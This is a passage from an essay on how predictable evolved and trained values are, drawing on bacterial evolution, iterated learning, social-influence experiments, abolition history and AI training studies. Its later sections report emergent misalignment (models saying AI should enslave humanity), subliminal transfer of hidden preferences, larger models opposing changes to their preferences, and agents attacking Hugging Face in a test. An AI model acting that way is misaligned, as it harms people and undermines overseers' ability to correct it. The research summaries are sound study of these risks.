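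Repetition and dependence on history can occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) describes populations of bacteria that received no new food for six years. Separate populations acquired many of the same mutations, and about a third of the places in the genome that repeatedly changed were statistically linked to changes elsewhere, as if earlier mutations had made later ones more likely. If those earlier mutations are very likely, an outcome can depend on its history and still be easy to predict.

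Forecasts generally get worse over time. Populations that have just separated tend to respond alike, while those that have been apart for longer, or have lived in more different places, are less likely to converge. But the right timescale depends on what we are predicting. Different populations became more alike over 1,000 generations on maltose, while the largest difference in Lenski's experiment took more than 30,000 generations to appear.

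### What bacteria can't tell us about motives

These experiments show how selection behaves when it can reach the same result by different means, which is also what Soares and Christiano disagree about. But none of the experiments measured motives, and most of the organisms in them have none, so they can't show how many kinds of motive would have served our ancestors as well as kindness did.

The most relevant finding is probably that populations that perform equally well where they evolved often perform differently elsewhere. Selection on glucose made Lenski's bacteria perform alike on glucose, but they could still differ on other foods. So two creatures that behave alike in the situations that shaped them may still have different dispositions. This supports Klurl's warning about young fleshlings who obey their parents.

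The evidence also suggests that how often kindness evolves depends on whether selection rewarded kindness itself or something that kindness helped with. If allies could reliably detect and reward real concern for others, kindness would resemble citrate use when there is little else to eat, and we should expect it to evolve often. If allies cared only about reliable cooperation, kindness would be more like the lactose mutation, which was one of several ways to do equally well. Soares takes this second view. But even in the lactose case, two-thirds of the populations took the common route. A trait needn't be rare just because alternatives exist, though nobody has a similar count for kindness.

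Close relatives are also poor evidence about distant ones. Chimpanzees, wolves and humans may all help members of their group because helping suits mammals, whose young depend on their mothers for milk. Octopuses are a better test because their last common ancestor with us was probably a small worm with very little intelligence. They evolved the ability to solve problems and use tools, but most live alone, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. High intelligence can therefore evolve without much family or group life. But an octopus learns little from other octopuses, and most of what it knows is lost when it dies. A species that builds technology has to pass on its knowledge, so it may need to be more sociable than one that is only intelligent.

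## Evidence from cultural transmission: what spreads, settles or disappears

Children learn nearly all of their language, ideas about fairness, and beliefs about which strangers deserve help from people who learned them from somebody else. Trapaucius thought this kind of transmission might favour korrigibility, but its effect depends on what happens to rare ideas as people pass them on. If rare ideas tend to disappear, culture will keep returning people to whatever they find natural, but if they sometimes multiply, a few chance events could give a whole society values that nobody would have predicted.

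### Learning from the last learner

In *iterated learning*, each person learns something from the previous person's output and then produces output for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner follows Bayes' rule:

P(idea given evidence) = P(evidence given idea) × P(idea) / P(evidence).

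P(idea) is the learner's *prior*, the probability they give the idea before seeing any evidence. Griffiths and Kalish include in it everything that makes one idea easier to adopt than another, such as limited memory or experience of other subjects, so it needn't be innate.

Suppose that people can be either suspicious of strangers or welcoming to them, and that every learner starts with a prior of 80% for suspicion and 20% for welcome. Each learner watches their teacher meet one stranger. Teachers act on their own view 95% of the time. A learner who sees a stranger welcomed should give the welcoming view a probability of

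(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%.

A learner who sees a stranger turned away should give it about 1%.

What happens next depends on how learners use these probabilities to choose a view. Some might *sample*, so that a learner who assigns the welcoming view a probability of 83% adopts it 83% of the time. Others might always adopt the more probable view. The table gives the chance that a learner at each point in the chain holds the welcoming view.

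| Position in the chain | Sampling, first teacher welcoming | Sampling, first teacher suspicious | Likelier view, first teacher welcoming | Likelier view, first teacher suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st learner | 79% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 5th | 37% | 16% | 80% | 20% |
| 10th | 24% | 19% | 67% | 33% |
| 20th | 20% | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| 50th | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

If learners sample, the chance that a learner holds the welcoming view settles at 20%, its prior, whoever the first teacher was. Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds for any number of ideas, as long as learners can eventually get from any idea to any other. The first teacher's behaviour is a single piece of evidence, while the prior affects every learner, so the teacher's influence fades. A single chain never stops changing, though, and on average stays suspicious for about 19 learners, then welcoming for about five.

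If learners always adopt the likelier view, the welcoming view settles at 50%. One observation outweighs the prior, so all learners copy what they see. Views change only in the 5% of cases when a teacher acts out of character, and these changes are equally common in both directions.

But the welcoming view disappears after a single learner if its prior is only 4%. Someone who sees a stranger welcomed compares 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038 with 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, and concludes that the teacher is a suspicious person who made an exception. With a prior of 6%, the view would have settled at 50%. A small difference in what people find natural can determine whether half of them hold an idea or none do.

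The first teacher's effect lasts longer when learners have better evidence. If sampling learners each watch three encounters instead of one, the welcoming view still ends up at 20%, but the first teacher's effect takes about 17 learners to halve, instead of two. If teachers never acted out of character, every learner in the chain would adopt the first teacher's view.

Speech may therefore not give Trapaucius a separate reason to expect korrigibility. If fleshlings learn by sampling, speech will lead them back to the views they already found easy to adopt. He would first have to show that korrigibility was one of those views.

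### What people do to the things they pass on

People in experiments often behave much as the sampling model predicts. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had people learn how one quantity depended on another, then used each person's answers as the examples for the next person. The chains converged on a rule in which one quantity rises steadily with the other. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), this took between one and four generations, whatever rule the chain began with.

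Rare forms can disappear just as quickly. Kirby, Cornish and Smith asked people to learn invented words for 27 meanings and passed each person's version on to the next. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) re-analysed their data and found that 27 different words had shrunk to between two and five within ten generations. A language with so few words is easy to learn but not very useful. In other chains of learners, the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning before passing the language on, and an average of about 16 words survived. A filter applied at every handover can therefore preserve variety that learners would otherwise lose.

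A slightly preferred trait can also become very common. Words like "most" have what linguists call monotonicity: if most dogs run fast, then most dogs run. The phrase "an even number of" lacks it, since an even number of dogs might run fast while an odd number run. Simple neural networks learn monotone words a little more easily. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation in which 300 generations of these networks taught each other, starting from random meanings. Monotone words consistently became dominant, but only for some settings of how much data each generation saw and how long it trained.

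Anthropologists call the forms that ideas drift toward *cultural attractors*. An anecdote that passes through many people will probably get shorter and acquire a better punchline, whoever tells it first. If the attractor is strong, we can forecast later versions without knowing the original, as long as we know how people tend to alter what they hear.

The simple model leaves out a lot, including that most children learn from several people and that the world itself provides evidence. In models that include either of these, the result depends on more than the learners' priors. People also accumulate improvements over generations, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared to a ratchet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes that laboratory experiments have reproduced this effect. People who inherit a badly designed fishing net will soon notice that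 it comes up empty. A mistaken view about strangers is harder to detect, so values may depend more than fishing nets do on what people already find natural.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

In these chains, each person sees only what the previous person produced. When people can see what a crowd has chosen, early accidents can last much longer.

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a music website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with no downloads. As in Pólya's urn, a song that got ahead early could attract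 more downloads because it was ahead.

In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. The researchers then ran the experiment again with the songs listed in order of downloads instead of scattered over a grid. This made it more obvious what other people liked, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. A later version with a very different group of participants gave similar results.

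Quality still mattered, as measured by how well a song did among people who couldn't see anyone else's choices. The best songs never did very badly in any world and the worst never did extremely well. But almost any other result was possible, so even someone who knew the quality of every song couldn't have reliably predicted which good song would come first.

Each world's outcome would also have looked obvious to anyone inside it. The more people copied each other, the more they seemed to agree about which songs were good. A critic who knew only one world could easily have explained its hits by their catchy tunes, unaware that different songs were popular in the other worlds.

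Some of this unpredictability might not have lasted. Arnout van de Rijt re-analysed the data and found that the worlds were gradually becoming more like the group that chose independently. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) explains that every download of an unpopular good song moved it up a little and made the next download more likely. Early luck may therefore have had more effect on how long the better songs took to rise than on whether they eventually rose.

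However, the experiment had no advertising, critics, or friends recommending songs. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, and stronger influence might preserve an early lead for longer.

### Parties that swapped sides

Macy and colleagues tried the same method on politics. They wrote 20 statements about unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies, choosing ones on which Democrats and Republicans had few settled opinions. In their first experiment, 2,271 Americans said whether they agreed with the statements. Participants in eight of the ten worlds could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, while those in the other two could not.

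When people could see this, the average gap between the parties more than doubled. But which party took which side varied from world to world. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. If we pick two influenced worlds and one issue at random, there is about a 49% chance that the parties swapped sides.

Before collecting any data, the researchers wrote down their predictions that influence would widen the gap between the parties and make their positions less predictable. Both predictions were correct. So a forecaster could say in advance that the parties would divide and that the way they divided would be unpredictable.

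The first ten people's answers predicted well how everyone after them would divide, with a correlation of 0.67. They were a better predictor than how the parties divided without influence, for which the paper gives a correlation of 0.18 in one place and apparently 0.43 in another.

Unlike the songs, the political worlds showed no sign of converging, probably because participants saw only which party was ahead, not by how much, so one dissenter rarely changed what the next person saw. In a simplified model where each new person joins the leading side 62% of the time, a one-vote lead eventually disappears in about 61% of cases (0.38 / 0.62). The chance of losing a ten-vote lead is that number to the tenth power, or less than 1%, so an early accident soon becomes almost impossible to reverse.

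In a second experiment, another 2,310 people had to explain why a party might hold each view and predict which party would favour it before giving their own opinion. This made them pay more attention to the issue and less to what others had said. This time, the positions the parties took without influence predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten answers did (0.42).

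Macy and colleagues conclude that outcomes become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than an idea's own appeal. They chose issues with little appeal to either party, so we can't infer from their experiment how easily views about abortion, or about killing one's neighbours, could have gone the other way. If most people in a society start out fairly kind, a few cruel early movers may have little effect, but they could matter much more on a new question, such as how to treat a type of creature nobody has met before.

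### Did the end of slavery depend on particular believers?

Historians can't rerun history in eight separate worlds, so it is hard to tell whether a moral change would have succeeded in any of them, like the strongest songs, or had merit but also needed luck, like other good songs that became hits. In 1750, slavery was legal across much of the world, and many educated people thought it natural. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and in the 1830s it began to free enslaved people in most of its empire. By the end of 1888, slavery was illegal throughout the Americas.

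In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares use abolition as an example of how accidents of culture add to those of biology. They credit an important part of abolition to Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and that they are equal in heaven's eyes. The same belief helped Christianity spread, because people who cared about distant souls felt obliged to send missionaries. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity would have turned against slavery without this religious stage, but they doubt that history supports that view. They add that we don't yet know whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without a universalist religion that people deeply believe in.

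Universalism can't be the whole explanation. Christians kept slaves for most of the religion's history, and slaveholders quoted the Bible in their own defence. The Chinese philosopher Mozi also taught something like caring about everybody more than three centuries before Christianity began. So many cultures may arrive at the idea of concern for all people, while a mass movement that acts on it against slavery may be much rarer.

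The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more specific argument for contingency in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), emphasising the Quakers, a small Protestant group. Campaigners such as Benjamin Lay spent decades persuading other Quakers that owning people was wrong, and most founders of the later British campaign against the slave trade were Quakers. MacAskill thinks that without such a campaign, slavery could plausibly have survived into a world with modern technology. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) traces the British movement to particular circumstances, including the political crisis of the American Revolution.

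The best-known argument on the other side is Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which held that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean sugar colonies declined and became less useful to industrial capitalism. If he was right, economic change would probably have ended slavery even without the Quakers. But Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable to Britain when Parliament banned it. Britain also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, around 40% of the government's annual spending. And industry doesn't reliably end forced labour, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used it on a huge scale.

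Resistance by enslaved people, like economics, could have led societies to converge on abolition. Enslaved people resisted wherever slavery existed, and their uprising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, led France to abolish slavery in its colonies in 1794, with little help from Quakers. Abolition could therefore come about in more than one way. It could also be reversed, as it was in 1802, when Napoleon restored slavery in colonies that France still controlled.

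Britain pressed other governments to follow its example in abolishing slavery, and its navy helped to force Brazil to stop importing slaves in 1850. Many countries' decisions to abolish slavery therefore had a shared cause, so we can't count each one as further evidence that abolition was bound to happen, even if Britain had never turned against slavery.

There is good evidence that the date and course of abolition depended on particular people. The evidence that slavery would still be legal today without them is much weaker, because their success left other routes to abolition untested. Yudkowsky and Soares need only the first claim to show that Klurl couldn't have predicted human values in detail, but they would need the second to show that broad opposition to slavery was a lucky accident.

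### Language models in conversation

AI systems now read much of each other's writing, and researchers can restart a group of them as often as they like. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two copies each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its own last five games, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

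Every group agreed on a single letter, which took about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Any letter would have worked equally well, and different runs often settled on different ones, but some letters won far more often than others.

When the list contained the whole alphabet, nearly every copy started with "A", so every group settled on "A". But groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have at the start. When one of Meta's Llama models had to choose between Q and M, it picked M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even choice. By the third game, M's share had risen to about 56%.

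The preference for M came from how the model reacted to its earlier games. When a copy had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it returned to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. The difference never appeared in a first game, when a copy had no history to react to. So testing each member of a group separately, with an empty memory, can miss a tendency that affects the whole group.

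The researchers also added copies that always played the losing letter, to see how many it took to change an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. One model abandoned its weaker letter without any outside pressure, even after every copy had agreed on it.

Conventions about letters are very different from values. The copies in these experiments also had no reason to prefer one letter over another, so the choice of letter is most like the political issues that neither party cared about.

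### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested whether text has attractors when language models pass it along a chain. They gave a model a human-written text and asked it to rephrase it, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 generations. They used 20 starting texts and six models, and measured how rude, positive, long and difficult the writing became.

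To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final score = *a* + *b* × initial score.

If *b* is 1, differences between the starting texts stay the same size. If *b* is 0, all the texts end up with the same score, so the attraction is as strong as possible. The attractor is the score that a text would keep if it started there, which is *a* / (1 − *b*). For example, if *a* is 0.06 and *b* is 0.4, texts drift toward 0.1.

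The text after many steps often differed significantly from the text after one, so a developer who checked only single answers would have missed some of the drift. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, and attractors were stronger for rudeness than for length. Further training could move an attractor, strengthen it or weaken it. Many different texts can end up with similar properties, which is encouraging for coarse forecasts, but a forecast may need revising whenever the developer changes the model.

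Anthropic described a more surprising attractor in the May 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked to each other without a set task, they nearly always began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. Many conversations then moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity and spiritual language, and some ended in emoji or silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The theme also appeared in about 13% of longer test conversations in which the model had a specific task or role.

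This theme would have been very hard to predict from a description of how Anthropic trained the model, but anyone who had watched ten of the conversations could have made a good guess about the eleventh. An outcome can be bizarre and unintended but still highly repeatable. Trapaucius would therefore be wrong to conclude that the theme was normal because it appeared so regularly, as would Klurl if he took its strangeness to mean that it was unpredictable.

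### What disappears when models learn from models

The copies in those experiments passed on text but didn't change. When developers train a new model on an older one's output, the new model can permanently lose some of what the older one could produce. Perez and colleagues cite several studies in which chains of models trained this way sometimes collapsed toward the most common outputs and stopped producing the rare ones.

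A phrase can disappear by chance when a new language model is trained on an old one's output. If the phrase makes up one in every 1,000 examples that the old model produces, and the new model learns from 1,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that none will contain the phrase. In that case, a new model with no other source for the phrase may never produce it, and then neither will any of its successors. Keeping some of the original human text in every generation's training data would give later models another chance to learn it.

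A rule that favours common forms speeds this up. In a simulation in *The Min-Max theory of language behavior* (2026), a word order that began at 8% fell below 1% by the fifth generation. This is only one simulation, and its method of passing on examples strengthened the more common form each time. Under Griffiths and Kalish's sampling rule, a form with a prior of 8% would have stayed at about 8%.

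Some traits may pass from one model to another even when nobody can see them in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this as *subliminal learning*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model, the student, on what was left. The student sometimes came to favour the same animal. This happened when the teacher and student started from the same underlying model, but generally not otherwise.

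Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a way to train a model further that uses fewer computing resources, because it adjusts a small add-on and leaves the model's original numbers unchanged. They found that the preference was passed on only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and that it disappeared when they adjusted the whole model instead. The best size also varied from animal to animal.

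The effect also depended on small details of wording. Models often receive a short opening instruction that says who they are. One student that learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when it received the same instruction as in training. The rate fell to 20% when the instruction called it ChatGPT, and to 13% when there was no instruction. The baseline was 9%.

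These results make it less likely that hidden preferences routinely pass from one model to the next, but don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, where Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the training service used. Nief and colleagues also found subliminal learning for several animals that Cloud and colleagues had missed. So a developer who reads all of a student model's training data and finds only numbers can be fairly confident about what the model will learn to say about numbers, but less confident that it will learn nothing else.

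## Evidence from trained AI systems

A company can train an AI system twice and change only the random factors, which nobody can do when raising a child. If the two systems end up with the same dispositions, the training recipe probably determines them, and someone who understood the recipe well enough could predict them. If the systems differ, even a perfect understanding of the recipe would not be enough to predict their dispositions. Researchers have made this comparison many times, mostly with small models, and whether the systems match depends on what the researchers measure.

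### Training the same model again

The two main sources of randomness in training are the starting values of the model's adjustable numbers and the shuffled order of the training text. A number called the *seed* determines both, so researchers can rerun training with different random choices by changing only the seed.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million adjustable numbers. Models of the same size nearly always got similar average scores on multiple-choice tests, but they often got different questions right. The researchers measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 40% of the questions by chance, a kappa of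 0.5 means that they agree on 70%.

So a forecaster could have predicted a new run's average score quite well, but not its individual answers. But two of the 50 runs had outlying average scores. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size, and in both the model's error had jumped during training.

Apart from such accidents, the random seed seems to matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds first become alike, then diverge sharply, and then, except for the smaller ones, slowly become alike again. Larger models do this faster. Convergence is also more reliable for common words than for rare ones. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) used the PolyPythias models and likewise found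 that larger models settle on a more stable result.

An average can also hide a split between success and failure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, reset its last layers at random, and trained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They varied the share of questions and repeated the training with 80 different seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost every model scored near zero because it couldn't answer in the right format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, with one still near zero and the other scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better.

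Someone who trained only one small model on the 10% mixture could have concluded either that the recipe works or that it doesn't. A version three times as large succeeded with every seed on the same mixture. This experiment reset only part of a finished model. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied full training runs and also found that abilities appeared suddenly and at random. They appeared when a model learned where in the text to find the information it needed.

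Most of these tests used questions much like the training data. Two studies from around 2020 show how much more models can differ on other kinds of questions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% when they had to recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar problems in systems for medical imaging, health records and other uses. They called the cause *underspecification*, meaning that many different models do equally well on the developer's test,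 so the developer gets an arbitrary one. Lenski's bacteria likewise performed alike on glucose but differently on other foods.

A recent example suggests that this still happens in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion parameters that researchers trained to reason in Greek three times, each with a different random seed. Changing the seed affected the scores more than any change they tried to the data or method. Depending on the seed, the model failed to give an answer in the requested form between 3% and 41% of the time. Yet all three versions reasoned entirely in Greek and at about the same length, which shows that one training recipe can fix some traits and leave others to chance. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.4 percentage points, but with only three runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

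### Which stage of training matters

If later stages of training mostly reveal tendencies the model acquired in the first stage, a forecaster should concentrate on the first stage. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this premise for 32 kinds of irrational decision-making in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. One kind is *anchoring*, in which a model that has just read "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" chooses a higher percentage than it otherwise would.

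The researchers used two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose second stage of training consisted of examples of following instructions. They repeated that stage three times for each model with different random seeds, then swapped the two sets of instructions and trained again. Models that shared the first stage had more similar biases than models that shared instructions, the opposite of what would be expected if the instructions caused the biases. Changing the seed made only a small difference. Versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, gave similar results.

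But a developer who tested the models after the first stage could easily have failed to foresee the bias that appeared later. On one measure of whether beliefs distort judgments of logic, where scores run from −1 to 1, both models scored close to zero at that point. After their usual second stage, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. The first stage may have determined how each model would react to instructions without producing much visible bias. The two models also differ in design, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the first-stage text from the effect of the design.

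### Insecure code and villains

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked it about other subjects. The model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice, though its new training data was only code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and about 6% of the time on a broader set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

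According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of a list of possible experimental results, including the actual finding. They rated it highly surprising. These researchers knew how language models are made, so this is a good example of experts failing to foresee a disposition from how a model was trained.

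The effect has been quite repeatable. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, one narrowly trained in medicine, one in finance and one in sport. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject eight times, giving 1,344 answers per model. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sports model, so most answers from all three were still acceptable. Someone who had seen the medical result could have forecast the sports result well.

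The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters from human writing, and that narrow training can bring out one of them. Researchers look for these characters with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that respond to different kinds of text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was the most effective at pushing the original model toward misalignment. In text from the model's first stage of training, this feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters.

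Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting a feature could bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

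These interventions are good evidence that the features affect behaviour. The evidence that villain stories created the features is weaker, because a feature for malice would respond to villains even if it had come from other training text. A more direct test would be to train a new model without such stories and see whether the effect disappears.

Bayes' rule suggests why a character might explain the results. Suppose a model has learned from the web that well-meaning programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1. A well-meaning programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole in one answer out of 100, and a malicious one does so in half of them. A malicious programmer is therefore 50 times as likely to write an insecure answer. Two such answers multiply the odds of malice by 2,500, so malice becomes 2.5 times as likely as good intentions. But if someone has asked for insecure code to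 use in a lesson, a well-meaning programmer would write it too, so the code is no evidence of malice. Real models don't switch characters so completely, and most of their answers stay acceptable even after thousands of examples.

If this explanation is right, many of a model's dispositions share a cause, so Christiano couldn't treat a thousand preferences as a thousand independent chances for kindness. But good behaviour could then spread as bad behaviour does, and developers might get more kindness than they trained for. Klurl was right that training can produce motives nobody asked for, but the motives here came from a familiar character type in human fiction, and such types are a much smaller class than all possible minds.

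### Do larger models want the same things?

If models draw their characters from the same human writing, they might end up with similar preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly gave each model two events and asked which it would prefer, then swapped the order and asked again.

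They assumed that each event *x* has an average value μ(*x*) to the model, with some random variation around it that follows a bell curve with variance σ²(*x*). The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The researchers found the values that best fitted some of the choices and checked how well they predicted others.

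The predictions were better for larger models. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular for 25% of sets of three options. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

More capable models also had more similar preferences to each other, even when different companies had made them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the companies train on overlapping text. This convergence would make forecasting easier, but the models had some preferences that no developer would choose. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, had changed. That trend goes against Trapaucius's hopes,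 although the researchers add that it doesn't show present models actively resisting changes. More encouragingly, larger models tended to dislike gaining power by force.

It is less clear how well these numbers measure stable values. The model had to choose one of two options, and the researchers averaged its choices over both orders. This prevents a habit of picking the first option from looking like a preference, but the values then describe an average, and any one answer may depend on the order of the options. Irrelevant changes in wording can also change a model's choices, and Itzhak and colleagues detect many of the biases they study this way. Van der Wal and colleagues had a related problem with tests of gender bias, where the results varied a lot between seeds. They suspect this was because the tests were unreliable, not because the models really differed.

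A stated preference may also fail to guide what a model does. In one test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60% of the time. The rankings were therefore related to the answers, but would have given the wrong forecast in many cases.

The 23 models also learned from much of the same writing, so they are not 23 independent tests of how minds turn out. Their agreement supports a forecast about the next language model trained on the web. It is much weaker evidence about a system that learns mainly by trial and error, and almost no evidence about aliens.

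### Random errors and consistent ones

When an AI system does something its developers didn't want, it may be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these with a standard division of error into *bias* and *variance*. Bias here means how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance means how much the answers scatter around their own average:

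error = bias² + variance.

Two kitchen scales each weigh a 100-gram block. One always shows 110 grams, so its bias is 10 and its variance is 0. The other shows 90 and 110 equally often, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. Both have a mean squared error of 100. You could predict and correct the first scale's error, but with the second you could predict only how often it will read too high, not whether it will do so next time.

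The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0% for the first scale and 100% for the second. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, safety questions, and software repair. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on each question.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. A model's longer attempts at a question were also more incoherent than its shorter attempts at the same question, though both were about equally accurate. So the pattern can't be explained only by hard questions requiring more reasoning. In one case, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about being disconnected.

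Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, systematic error fell faster than random variation. From such results, they predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

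Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. These invented numbers show how:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Later | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% |

The later model scatters less than the earlier one, and only looks more of a "hot mess" because its bias has fallen even further.

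A more important limitation is that most of the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had aimed at roughly the right thing. In real use, developers may reward something slightly different from what they want. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias from this source could come to dominate as models improve, because a better model would pursue the flawed target more accurately. They also tested the same finished models repeatedly, so their variance measures how much one model's behavior changes between occasions, not how much dispositions would differ if someone trained the model again.

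These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked for single-letter answers and averaged many of them. The results here measure the scatter in answers that often followed long reasoning. A model could have stable preferences on average and still answer erratically after reasoning at length.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. When the researchers averaged answers from several attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. But an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't average that action with others it might have taken. Copies of a model can also fail together. In a security test in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.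 Hundreds of agents would almost never have joined the same attack if each had misbehaved rarely and independently, so they must have had a common cause.

### Forecasting the worst answer

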